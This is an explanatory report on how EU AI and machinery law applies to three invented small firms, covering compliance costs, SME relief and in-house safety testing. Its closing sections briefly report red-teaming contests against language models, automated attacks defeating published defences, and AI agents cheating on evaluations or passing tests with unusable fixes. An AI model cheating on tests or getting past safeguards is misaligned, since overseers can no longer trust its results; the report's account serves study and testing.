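In September 2025 a group of industry associations raised the ambiguity in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They asked the Commission to suspend the assessment rules for these AI systems until at least 24 months after an official guide had settled the meaning. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, opposed any delay, saying the text is already clear. It also noted that notified bodies can qualify without harmonised standards by demonstrating their procedures on test models. Its paper is less persuasive on the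 meaning of the text, because it treats "machines using AI" and machines with "self-evolving behaviour" as the same thing, which is the point in dispute. Its warning about delay has held up better, because the 24 months would still not have started if the Commission had agreed to the associations' request.

The Commission's guide to the new law is still unfinished. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running summary by a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. None of them covers AI safety functions, and the drafting group had not agreed on its text about those functions. Even when finished, the guide won't be binding. The invented robot firm therefore has about six weeks until the law applies and no official answer about its AI safety functions.

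According to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), certificates under the old directive stay valid until they expire, and a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both. A firm that already has a certificate therefore wouldn't have to start the whole assessment again.

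### What the 2025 robot standard adds

Robot makers have their own standard, ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition is the first full revision since 2011. The old edition set performance level d as the default for most safety functions. The new one describes the functions and the reliability they need in more detail, adds cybersecurity, and includes the previously separate specification for robots that share space with people. It also uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be dangerous with a knife.

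For the invented robot firm, the standard specifies, among other things, how much separation the arm must keep and how reliably the stop circuit must work. But it sets no test for how often a learned detector may miss a crouching worker, and the detector is the part of the product that a notified body will find hardest to judge.

Older machinery standards have the same limitation. In April the Commission reported on its review of about 670 of them for use under the new regulation, and said it would add restrictions where they didn't cover new requirements such as AI safety. A firm that fully complies with a familiar standard therefore can't assume that it still has a full presumption of conformity.

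### What the move to Section B changed

The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to the robot firm. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the only parts still applying directly to such products are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision that lets member states allow real-world testing, and some closing articles.

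By 2 August 2028, the Commission will add the matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. They have two months to object and can extend that by two more, so the Commission would have to finish by early April 2028 to allow for the full four months.

Some of the work will be light because the Machinery Regulation already has rules on logging and control, but training data will need more. The regulation does not currently tell the invented robot firm to check whether its training images include people in wheelchairs, or workers in dark overalls against a dark floor. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, gives vision systems that detect humans as an example of the AI concerned, and cautions that the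 reform's effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

Until there are AI standards specific to machinery, a maker can use those harmonised under the AI Act. The only one so far, EN 18286, covers quality management. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery is planned.

The move also leaves an interval of about eighteen months, starting in January 2027, in which a notified body can assess the robot's detector only against the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. In 2025 the notified bodies had agreed that machinery assessors could check the AI Act's requirements without a full designation under that Act, but their agreement relied on an article that no longer covers machinery.

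The dispute over frozen models also affects the new rules. The delegated acts will cover AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), which applies only if the product needs a third-party assessment. If a frozen detector inside the firm's own arm doesn't need to go to a notified body, it probably falls outside the new AI requirements too. The reading of a single undefined phrase may therefore determine both who examines the detector and whether any AI-specific rules apply to it.

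### The water firm and critical infrastructure

The invented water firm's chlorine controller falls under the AI Act's critical-infrastructure category only if it is a safety component.

Under the amended Article 3(14) of the European Union's AI Act, a component can count as a safety component either because its purpose is safety or because its failure would be dangerous. Article 6(1a) excludes components used only for optimisation, but under Article 6(1b) that exclusion does not apply where a failure would endanger health and safety.

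A controller that decides how much disinfectant goes into drinking water seems to qualify as a safety component by its purpose alone, since disinfection exists to prevent disease. The Act's original preamble, however, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A waterworks can't function without dosing chlorine, so the controller doesn't seem to fit that description. Still, a preamble can't override an article, and under Article 6(1b) the deciding factor is now the danger that a failure would pose.

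| What the AI does | Conventional safeguards | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the dosing pump directly | Alarms that an operator must notice | Safety component |
| Chooses a dose within fixed limits | Independent sensors that trip on high and low chlorine | Open to argument |
| Forecasts how much chlorine to buy | None needed, since it never affects the dose | Not a safety component |

A careful engineer would choose the middle design, but the law doesn't say whether to judge the AI's failure with the safeguards working or without them. Counting the safeguards would reward good design, while ignoring them would make nearly every process controller in a water works high-risk and defeat the stated aim of narrowing the category. But safeguards fail too, and the earlier calculation shows how much it matters whether they share a sensor with the AI.

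The firm can improve its position by selling the controller only for works with independent high and low trips, or by supplying the trips itself. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. But a condition buried in a manual would be weak evidence, particularly if the firm knew that customers ignored it.

If the controller is high-risk, Article 43 gives the firm a procedure called internal control. The firm checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and confirms that its design process and monitoring of the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system with its national authority. No outsider has to review the system or its documentation before sale. An authority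 can demand the documentation afterwards, most likely because something has gone wrong.

If the firm concludes that the controller isn't a safety component, it doesn't have to notify anyone. By contrast, a provider that uses the Act's separate exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk must document its reasoning and register. So the national register will omit water systems whose makers wrongly concluded that they weren't safety components.

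In practice, the customer may examine the firm more strictly than anyone else. A water utility, for example, is responsible for the safety of the water it supplies, and its engineers can refuse to connect a controller without evidence that it is safe. Some customers will check more thoroughly than others, and a small municipal works may know no more about AI than the firm selling to it.

### Attacks on the control system

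Both invented products connect to industrial networks, where an attacker could cause the same harm as a fault. Even a trip with a low failure rate gives no protection if an attacker can switch it off over the network.

The main standard is the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. Under it, engineers divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them, and give each zone a security level from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against attackers with sophisticated tools and extensive resources. One part covers how suppliers develop products securely, and another covers what a component must be able to do. For the water firm, the most useful consequence is that the chlorine trip belongs in a zone the AI controller can't write to.

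The Machinery Regulation requires the robot firm to protect safety software against corruption and to make control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, adds duties such as handling vulnerabilities and supplying security updates. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements start to apply to the invented water firm. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, so the water firm can do that work once.

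The robot firm has to meet the machinery rules almost eleven months before the Cyber Resilience Act's. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine-tool industry, asked the Commission to align the two dates because two compliance cycles would burden small manufacturers most. ETUC replied to the earlier request that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fully cover the machinery requirements, and that firms which had ignored years of notice would probably waste a further delay. The Commission said in April that it foresaw no postponement. It was relying on a new standard, EN 50742, which the standards bodies aimed to publish in October 2026, less than four months before the machinery rules apply. The industry has the better argument on this point because that is too little time to design a product around a standard, though the security practices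 in IEC 62443 have been available for years.

Guidance for plant operators is consistent with the design advice above. In December 2025 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and four other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. The agencies tell operators to understand how AI fails, consider whether a plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and keep human oversight and safe fallbacks. They are especially wary of letting language models make safety decisions. The principles are not binding, but the operators they address are the water firm's customers, so a 20-person firm could usefully answer them point by point in its sales documents.

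### Does the outside check follow the danger?

The invented robot firm's worst likely accident would kill one worker, or perhaps two, but contaminated water can reach a whole town before anyone notices. In May 2000, bacteria entered a well at Walkerton, Ontario, a town of some 5,000 people, where the chlorine dose was too low. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. No AI was involved, and the public inquiry found that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors, which are conventional safeguards of the kind described earlier, would have prevented the outbreak.

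The Machinery Regulation's criteria for deciding which products need the strictest assessment include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they could avoid it, and whether standards exist. A chlorine controller without independent trips would score high on all of these, partly because people can't see bacteria in their water and so wouldn't know to avoid it. These criteria apply only to machinery, and the AI Act has no equivalent test for deciding which listed uses need a notified body.

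One reason to treat the two products differently is the time available to catch a fault. A water works has trained operators and takes regular samples, and bad water often takes hours to reach customers. A worker near a moving robot arm has no such time. Another reason, given in the AI Act's preamble, is that certifiers have experience with product safety, so the Act limits outside assessment of other AI systems, at least at first. This explains the difference better than the danger does, since Europe has had notified bodies for machinery for decades and has none for water-treatment software.

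How much the water firm needs an outside check depends on the plant. If the plant has independent trips on separate sensors, an assessor of the AI would add fairly little, and the money would be better spent on testing the trips. Without them, only the twenty people who wrote the system have to examine it, even though it could poison a town. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to critical infrastructure by delegated act. A narrower rule would target the danger more accurately by letting a maker assess its own controller if an independent safety system limits it, and requiring an outside assessor otherwise.

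## What does compliance cost a small firm, and how far do the rules lighten the load?

If the hypothetical water firm had to pay for an outside assessment, the fees would be only about a quarter of its first-year compliance costs, according to the most widely used estimates. The rest would go on staff, procedures and paperwork. Much of this costs a firm of 20 people nearly as much as a firm of 100, which is the main argument for lighter rules for small firms.

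### What the money buys

The largest yearly compliance cost is usually paying someone to read the rules, write the technical file, answer the auditors and notice when a standard changes. This work takes up most of one job, whether the firm has 12 staff or 100.

The amount of test data a firm needs depends on what it claims about its product. A multinational making the same claim as the invented X-ray firm would also need 139 positive X-rays, but it would find them more easily because it already sells to hundreds of hospitals.

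The test equipment a firm needs depends more on the product than on the firm. The invented X-ray firm needs little beyond computers. The invented robot firm needs a spare arm, a fenced test cell, dummies and instruments that measure stopping distance. It could hire some of these at subsidised prices. The invented water firm cannot test an overdose on a town's water supply, so it needs a pilot plant or a good simulation.

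Few small firms can afford to employ a red team, so most hire adversarial testers by the day, and a product that is harder to test takes more days. Part of the cost of a quality management system is fixed, since even a tiny firm needs version control, and the rest grows with the number of people to train. Notified bodies charge by the hour, and a long file takes them as long to review from a small firm as from a large one.

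A firm with one product must also pay salaries while it waits for certification, with no revenue from that product. A large company can cover the wait with income from its other products. Most published estimates leave out the cost of waiting.

### The 2021 study behind most of the figures

The best-known estimate comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission ordered while drafting the AI Act. Using a method from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, they listed the tasks that a rule creates, estimated the hours for each, and multiplied by a wage. For an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €29,277 a year, about 17% of the development cost. Robustness and accuracy cost the most (€10,733), followed by human oversight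 (€7,764), documents and records (€4,390), information for users (€3,627) and training data (€2,763). Firms would do some of this work anyway, and they get quicker with practice, so the researchers cut the estimate for 2025 by about 36%.

Some of the inputs look low. Most experts at the study's own workshop thought its wage of €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The researchers set testing at €10,000 when they compared their results with other industries, although the figures they had collected ran from €100 to €1 million. They also assumed that the firm already owned its test infrastructure, and they left out the cost of lawyers and consultants, whom small firms rely on more than large ones do.

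The QMS figures, by contrast, rest on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, about what a 100-person firm with one medical device pays under the MDR. He estimated that setting up a QMS and taking one product through assessment costs between €193,000 and €330,000. Upkeep adds €71,400 a year, of which €62,400 is one employee's salary. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought his numbers were the most realistic. So the figure that people quote most often for the AI Act is an MDR estimate from one well-informed person at a multinational. It's a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on a sample of small manufacturers.

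Renda and colleagues then scaled the figures down for smaller firms. They assumed that half of the set-up and audit costs are fixed, that the other half grows with staff numbers, and that upkeep is entirely fixed:

first-year cost = fixed part + variable part × (staff / 100)

For a firm with no quality management system (QMS), the fixed part is €167,100 to €235,625 and the variable part is €97,300 to €165,825. With 12 staff, the low estimate of the total is 167,100 + 97,300 × 0.12, or about €179,000.

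| Staff | First-year cost, one product | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | €179,000–€256,000 | €14,900–€21,300 |
| 20 | €187,000–€269,000 | €9,300–€13,400 |
| 30 | €196,000–€285,000 | €6,500–€9,500 |
| 100 | €264,000–€401,000 | €2,600–€4,000 |

A firm with 12 staff pays about two-thirds as much as a firm with 100. This figure assumes a half-and-half split, which nobody has measured.

The hypothetical water firm does its own assessment, so it doesn't pay for a notified body's audits and reviews. This lowers its first-year cost from €187,000–€269,000 to €137,000–€197,000, of which €62,400 is for the compliance employee.

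The study concluded that the Act would not make investment by small firms substantially unprofitable. As a reference, it used the cost of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which was €330 to €495 per employee. Its estimate for AI is about eight times as much per employee for a 100-person firm without a QMS, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

### The argument over €400,000

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to claim that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025, and a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, the researchers' institute, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It said the think tank had ignored what firms already do and had apparently applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. CEPS thought the think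 tank had probably reached €400,000 by just adding €330,000 for set-up to €71,400 for upkeep.

That sum is a fair upper estimate of the first year for a 100-person firm that starts from nothing. The main disagreement was about how many firms do. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left the QMS out of their impact assessment because most makers of AI already have one, and said that including it would be "misleading". Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's paper, included it. Each was right about some firms. The MDR requires the invented X-ray firm to have a QMS regardless of the AI Act. No comparable product law covers the invented water firm's controller, so the AI Act may well be the first law to require the firm to have one.

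Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, used the €400,000 figure to calculate that QMS costs would cut an average small or medium-sized firm's profits by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin. His calculation applies the first-year cost to every year, but upkeep is €71,400, so the cut in later years would be about 7%. However, €10 million is the most that a firm can turn over and still be sure of counting as small, so the same bill would take a much larger share of profits at most small firms.

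The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial cost for a 50-person firm at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. The low end of that initial cost is about the same as the 2021 study's highest figure for a firm of that size (€319,000, including upkeep).

### A budget for the invented X-ray firm

Published estimates rarely show how compliance affects one firm's accounts. In this worked example, 50 hospitals each pay the invented X-ray firm €30,000 a year, giving it a turnover of €1.5 million. The firm spreads its one-off costs over five years, the longest that an MDR certificate lasts. The QMS cost is the midpoint of the 2021 study's formula for 12 staff, and the annual audit cost comes from the same study. The other prices are invented.

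| Cost | One product | Three products |
|---|---|---|
| QMS and information-security system, with first audits | €132,000 | €132,000 |
| Test images and labels | €62,000 | €146,000 |
| Computers for testing | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Adversarial testers, 20 days per product | €24,000 | €72,000 |
| Technical files and clinical evaluations | €30,000 | €90,000 |
| Notified body's review of the files | €25,000 | €75,000 |
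| **One-off total** | **€283,000** | **€525,000** |
| One-off total spread over five years, per year | €56,600 | €105,000 |
| Regulatory specialist (one, then one and a half), per year | €90,000 | €135,000 |
| Annual audit | €9,000 | €9,000 |
| Monitoring and retesting, per year | €15,000 | €45,000 |
| **Cost per year** | **€170,600** | **€294,000** |
| Turnover | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| **Share of turnover** | **11.4%** | **6.5%** |

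The line for test images is based on the 1,112 X-rays the firm needs to report results for each of four hospitals. Two radiologists label every image at €10 a reading, and contracts and data extraction cost €10,000 per hospital. Later products need new images but can reuse the contracts, which halves the hospital costs.

Compliance costs about €171,000 a year for the first product and about €62,000 for each further one. This favours companies with a range of products and tempts a small firm to apply one certificate to uses the firm never tested. The 6.5% share is optimistic because it is based on all three products selling equally well. If the second and third each bring in half as much as the first, the share is 9.8%.

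Cash is a more urgent problem than the average yearly cost. By the end of its first year, the firm has paid out €397,000 without selling anything. Its other 11 staff, at €75,000 each, cost about €69,000 a month, so a four-month wait for a certificate costs nearly as much as the whole one-off bill. The developers can use some of that time to start on the next product.

Most of this cost comes from the MDR. By the study's figures, the AI Act would add about €30,000 to €62,000 in one-off costs for a firm that already has a QMS, excluding the information-security system already in the budget. Adding the study's yearly cost for the requirements, after the 36% cut, brings the total to between €25,000 and €31,000 a year, or about 2% of turnover. Some of that overlaps with testing already in the table.

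### What the amended AI Act takes off the bill

The AI Act has five main reliefs for small firms. The wording of three of them now comes from the European Union's Omnibus.

- Article 11, documentation: an SME may supply the required information in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission has to draw up. Notified bodies must accept the form.
- Article 17, quality management: procedures in proportion to the firm's size, with no loss of rigour.
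- Article 63, simplified quality management: an SME may meet certain elements of the QMS in a simplified way, provided that it has no partner or linked enterprises. The Commission has to issue guidelines on which elements.
- Article 62, fees: notified bodies must take SMEs' needs into account and reduce their assessment fees in proportion to size and market. The Act doesn't fix a percentage.
- Article 99, fines: for most breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs it is whichever is lower.

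The relief on fines is the easiest to measure. The invented X-ray firm, with a turnover of €1.5 million, could be fined at most €45,000 for breaking the high-risk requirements, while the maximum fine for a large company is at least €15 million.

The EU's fee relief is much vaguer than the FDA's fixed quarter-price rate, because a European firm has to negotiate with its notified body. But the Act requires the Commission to regularly assess what certification costs SMEs and work with member states to lower those costs, as Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes.

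The form in Article 11 saves writing time, and notified bodies must accept it, but they can still find its evidence insufficient. The X-ray firm also gains little from Article 63, because the MDR still requires a full QMS.

The hypothetical water firm gains the most. If the forthcoming guidelines halved the cost of setting up its QMS, it would save between €24,000 and €48,000, roughly a fifth of its first-year bill. It would still need the compliance employee and the test data.

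The hypothetical robot firm does not directly get any of these reliefs, because machinery is now outside the Act's main rules. Article 63 is not on the list of articles that the Commission's new machinery requirements must reflect. Unless the Commission chooses otherwise, a 30-person robot maker may therefore need a heavier quality management system than a 200-person maker of water controllers.

Some of the reliefs now also cover "small mid-caps", a class the Commission proposed because companies face a sharp increase in obligations once they pass 250 staff (European Commission, *Simplification measures to save EU businesses €400 million annually*, 2025). These are firms too big to be SMEs, with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. They get the simplified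 form, the proportionate QMS, priority in some regulatory sandboxes and the lower cap on most fines, though not on fines for prohibited AI practices. Article 63 does not apply to them.

### Does an outside investor cost a start-up its relief?

The Act now takes its definition of an SME from a 2003 Commission recommendation, which sets how much of an owner's staff and finances a firm must count as its own. An owner with 25% to 50% of the capital or votes is normally a partner enterprise, and the firm adds the matching share of that owner's staff. An owner with most of the votes, or with control by other means, is a linked enterprise, and the firm adds all of the owner's staff and finances.

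The rules make exceptions for investors that start-ups often have. Venture capital companies, universities and institutional investors can hold between 25% and 50% of a firm without counting as its partners, as long as they don't control it. The same applies to business angels (wealthy individuals who regularly invest in young firms) if together they have invested less than €1.25 million in the firm.

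Article 63 is stricter than the general SME definition, because having a partner enterprise rules out the simplified quality management system even if the firm is still an SME after counting the partner's staff.

| Ownership of the invented X-ray firm | Still an SME? | Simplified QMS under Article 63? |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund holds 30%, no control | Yes | Yes |
| University holds 30%, no control | Yes | Yes |
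| Equipment maker with 500 staff holds 30% | Yes, if the combined finances fit: 12 + 150 = 162 staff | No |
| Equipment maker with 1,000 staff holds 30% | No: 12 + 300 = 312 staff | No |
| Venture fund holds 60% of the votes | Only if the fund and the other companies it controls fit within the limits | No |
| Founders hold everything, and the firm owns a US sales subsidiary | Yes, if the combined figures fit | No, on a literal reading |

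A firm therefore keeps the relief after an ordinary minority investment from a venture fund. The relief is at risk when a fund takes a majority or gains the right to appoint most of the board, which can happen after several rounds of funding. The last row is odd because a firm seems to lose the relief by setting up a two-person subsidiary to sell to American hospitals, though this doesn't make it any better at running a QMS. The condition was probably meant to keep subsidiaries of large groups from claiming the relief, and the guidelines could usefully say so.

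### Did the Omnibus mostly buy time?

The European Commission estimated that its Omnibus proposal for the AI Act would save companies and public authorities between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. It did no impact assessment for the proposal, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real options to compare. The estimates often build on the Act's original 2021 impact assessment, so they probably still contain some of its assumptions. The Commission consulted small firms in the autumn of 2025 through a panel that drew 106 written replies, but it relied mainly on its own analysis.

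Sources disagree about which measure produces the largest saving. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from simpler technical documentation. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) attributes almost the same sum, €222.75 million a year, to the plan to drop companies' duty to train their staff in AI. Either way, the three invented firms would save little. SMEs already had the right to simplified documentation, so extending it helps only larger companies, and Parliament and Council kept the training duty in a weaker form.

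The Jacques Delors Centre also objects that the Commission counted savings but left out costs, such as those to companies that prepared for the original deadline and may have to adapt again.

By contrast, Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time.

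On these figures, she is right about the invented water firm. If it delays hiring a compliance employee by the full sixteen months, it saves about €83,000 at the study's salary, more than the simplified QMS is likely to save it. But the delay only postpones that cost. She is wrong about the invented robot firm, because a different law now covers it.

Delay has some value if firms get standards and guidance in the meantime. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, welcomed it for that reason, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) records that stakeholders often wanted clarity about the existing rules more than new ones. But if the remaining standards arrive only months before the deadline, a small firm will have spent another sixteen months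 not knowing what to build.

### Should a small maker face lighter rules?

The case for lighter rules starts from the table of costs per employee. A fixed cost that a company of 100 can afford may keep a firm of 12 out of the market, and some of the stakeholders whom Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid regulated AI for this reason. If the invented X-ray firm gives up, its would-be customers may have no triage software, and a patient with a collapsed lung would then wait in the ordinary queue, so stricter rules don't automatically improve safety.

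The argument against lighter rules for small firms is that a faulty medical device or robot arm can injure someone just as badly whether its maker employs 30 people or 3,000. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civil society, supports simpler rules for small firms in its paper *Digital Omnibus* but wants no compromise on safety.

Small firms may need more checking before sale than large ones. They have fewer units in use, so a rare fault takes longer to show up. They are also harder to deter with penalties after sale. A firm with little money can go bankrupt instead of compensating its victims, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, and Article 99 caps its fines at a few per cent of a small turnover. If the threat of paying later is weak, regulators have to rely more on the evidence they require before sale.

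I think this last argument is a good reason not to lower the standard of proof, but it is no reason to make small firms pay the full cost of meeting it. Reduced fees, free guidance and subsidised test data all lower that cost without removing any evidence, though taxpayers or the notified body's other customers pay the difference.

Simplifying procedures is harder to judge, because some of them matter less in a small firm and others matter more. A company of 500 needs a written procedure for passing complaints from the support desk to the engineers. In a firm of 12, the person who answers the phone may be the engineer, and a one-line log is enough. Independent review matters more in a small firm. A large company can ask a second team to check a test, but in the invented X-ray firm everyone able to check the test probably helped to build the software. The guidelines on Article 63 could safely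 simplify the rules on handing work between departments, but they should keep the requirement for independent review unchanged.

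## How much testing can a small firm do itself?

A small firm can do most of its ordinary safety testing with its own staff, because the work depends mainly on knowing where the product will operate and what goes wrong there. It is much less able to imitate a skilled attacker, and it can't produce data from places where it has no customers.

### What a red team would try

Most of a red team's work on products like these doesn't resemble hacking. For the three invented firms, its list of things to try might begin like this:

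| | X-ray triage | Chlorine controller | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | Rotated images, chest drains, a child's X-ray | Muddy water after a storm, a burst main | A worker crouching, or hidden behind a sheet of plywood |
| Sensor faults | A dead strip in the X-ray detector | An analyser that freezes or drifts | A dirty lens, late camera frames |
| Misuse by operators | Treating unflagged X-rays as clear | Silencing an alarm that keeps sounding | Moving the camera to make room for a pallet |
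| Tampered data | Wrong labels in the training set | False readings on the plant network | An altered model file |

Listing unusual inputs requires people who know the workplace. A radiographer could list thirty awkward kinds of X-ray in an afternoon, and customers of the invented water firm will remember the storms that disrupted their works. The engineers who built the product can simulate most sensor faults.

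Misuse is harder to test in-house because the staff already know how the product is supposed to work, so the firm has to watch real users. The FDA's guidance on human-factors testing suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. The invented X-ray firm would therefore need at least 15 radiologists, which is more people than it employs.

The scarcest skill is deliberately attacking the system, which takes someone who understands how learned models fail under manipulation and, for the water firm, how industrial networks work. The security start-up Gray Swan runs contests in which the public tries to make language models misbehave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports that only 1,179 of 4,508 contest participants ever succeeded. Many of the others may have given up quickly, but a firm should not expect much from an engineer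 who spends only an afternoon on such attacks.

Testers also need to make many attempts. In an earlier contest with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. At that rate, a tester who made 20 attempts would have about an even chance of finding nothing. If the invented X-ray firm can afford only 20 days of paid outside testers, it should use them for attacks and do the other testing itself.

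### Free tools

UK AISI released Inspect, a free framework for testing language models and agents, in 2024. The tester supplies the test cases, a procedure for running the model on them and a scorer that marks the answers, and Inspect logs every run. Inspect would suit the invented X-ray firm if the firm added a language model that drafts notes for radiologists. Testing an image classifier or a dosing controller with it would require extra code.

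Singapore's AI Verify toolkit suits the X-ray firm's product better. It tests models that classify images or make predictions from tables. For example, it measures how far accuracy falls when images are blurred or noisy, and how results differ between groups of people. A related toolkit, Project Moonshot, covers language models. AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark, and its standard image tests don't cover chest drains, so the firm still has to collect X-rays that show them.

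The hypothetical water firm can use EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency that models how chlorine travels and decays in a pipe network. EPANET doesn't simulate the treatment process, so the firm has to write its own model of the dosing tank. The robot firm can test thousands of movements in a free simulator such as Gazebo, but simulated camera images tend to be cleaner than images from a real factory.

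These tools still take staff time. ISO 13485, the quality standard for device makers, requires a firm to validate software that it uses in its quality system, including free software. The X-ray firm would therefore have to document that AI Verify gives correct results on its kind of image before relying on them.

### One test, from hazard to report

The invented water firm's hazard list might include "The chlorine analyser drifts and reads too high, so the controller doses too little."

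Before running any tests, the firm writes down the pass limit. The World Health Organization's guidelines for drinking water call for at least 0.5 mg of free chlorine per litre after at least 30 minutes of contact, so the true level at the tank's outlet must not drop below 0.5 mg per litre in any test case.

It then builds the cases in its simulator from the 36 combinations of three drift speeds, three flow rates, two water temperatures and two qualities of incoming water. The simulated works has a second analyser. When the two readings differ by more than a set amount, a conventional relay switches the pump to a fixed backup dose, which takes ten minutes to have an effect.

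A rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose the controller aims for 0.8 mg per litre and holds the faulty reading exactly there. The true level then falls as fast as the analyser drifts, and it goes on falling for ten minutes (a sixth of an hour) after the relay acts:

lowest level = 0.8 − gap − (drift per hour / 6)

| Drift per hour | Time to reach 0.5 with no second analyser | Lowest level, gap of 0.2 | Lowest level, gap of 0.1 |
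|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mg/l | 6 hours | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 mg/l | 1 hour | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 mg/l | 20 minutes | **0.45 (fail)** | 0.55 |

With a gap of 0.2, the 12 cases with the fastest drift fail. The firm narrows the gap to 0.1 and reruns all 36 cases, because a fix for one hazard can cause another. The narrower gap will probably trigger more false alarms, and operators who tire of an alarm may switch it off. The firm can count the false alarms by replaying a year of ordinary plant readings.

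The report can be short. It needs the hazard, the limit and the reason for it, the version numbers of the controller and the simulator, every result, the change the firm made and the doubts that remain. The results should include the failed run, because an assessor who sees only passes can't tell whether anything could fail the test. The main doubt here is the simulator, so the firm should also show that the simulator reproduces a real sensor fault from a plant's logs. The "no second analyser" column belongs in the customer's instructions, so that customers without a second analyser know how quickly an operator would have to notice the fault.

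### Letting AI do the testing and the paperwork

A firm of 12 has few people to do the testing, so it has good reason to give some of it to AI. But most of the evidence on automated red teaming comes from attacks on language models, so it applies only loosely to an X-ray classifier.

Rob Mulla and colleagues, in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated attacks had a success rate of 69.5%, against 47.6% for manual ones, but only about 5% of participants automated anything, and they may have been the most skilled. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Their automated attacks beat most of them, while the more than 500 people in a contest collectively beat all 12. Automation lets a firm repeat known kinds of attack many times at little expense, but a system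 that withstands them may still fail against an attack that a person would think of.

AI can also mark test results. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the think tank RAND, compared five language models with non-expert human graders on tasks such as marking essays and spotting harmful replies. Using a single rubric cut the models' error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than elaborate set-ups did. In several cases the models matched or beat the human graders. But a non-expert is the wrong comparison for judging whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, so the invented X-ray firm would first have to compare an AI grader with its radiologists.

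Government testers also use people to check AI grading. UK AISI used a language model to search records of AI agents' work for cheating, checked the model against cases that people had found by hand, and still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people review every successful case of cheating it reported using a similar tool, and warns that the tool may have missed others.

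Using AI for drafting saves more time. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), Umut Eser and colleagues tested a tool that drafts summaries for US drug-trial applications. It cut the time for a first draft from an estimated 100 hours for experienced writers to under four. An assessor scored the two drafts at about 70% and 78% for quality and found no critical regulatory errors, but noted poor emphasis and unclear writing. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the tool, and a drug application is not a device file, so the result is encouraging but not decisive.

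Work that passes an automatic check can still be unusable. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, had an agent fix real software issues. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but reviewers who read 15 of its fixes found none ready to use, and each needed 42 minutes of repair on average. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the 38% is out of date.

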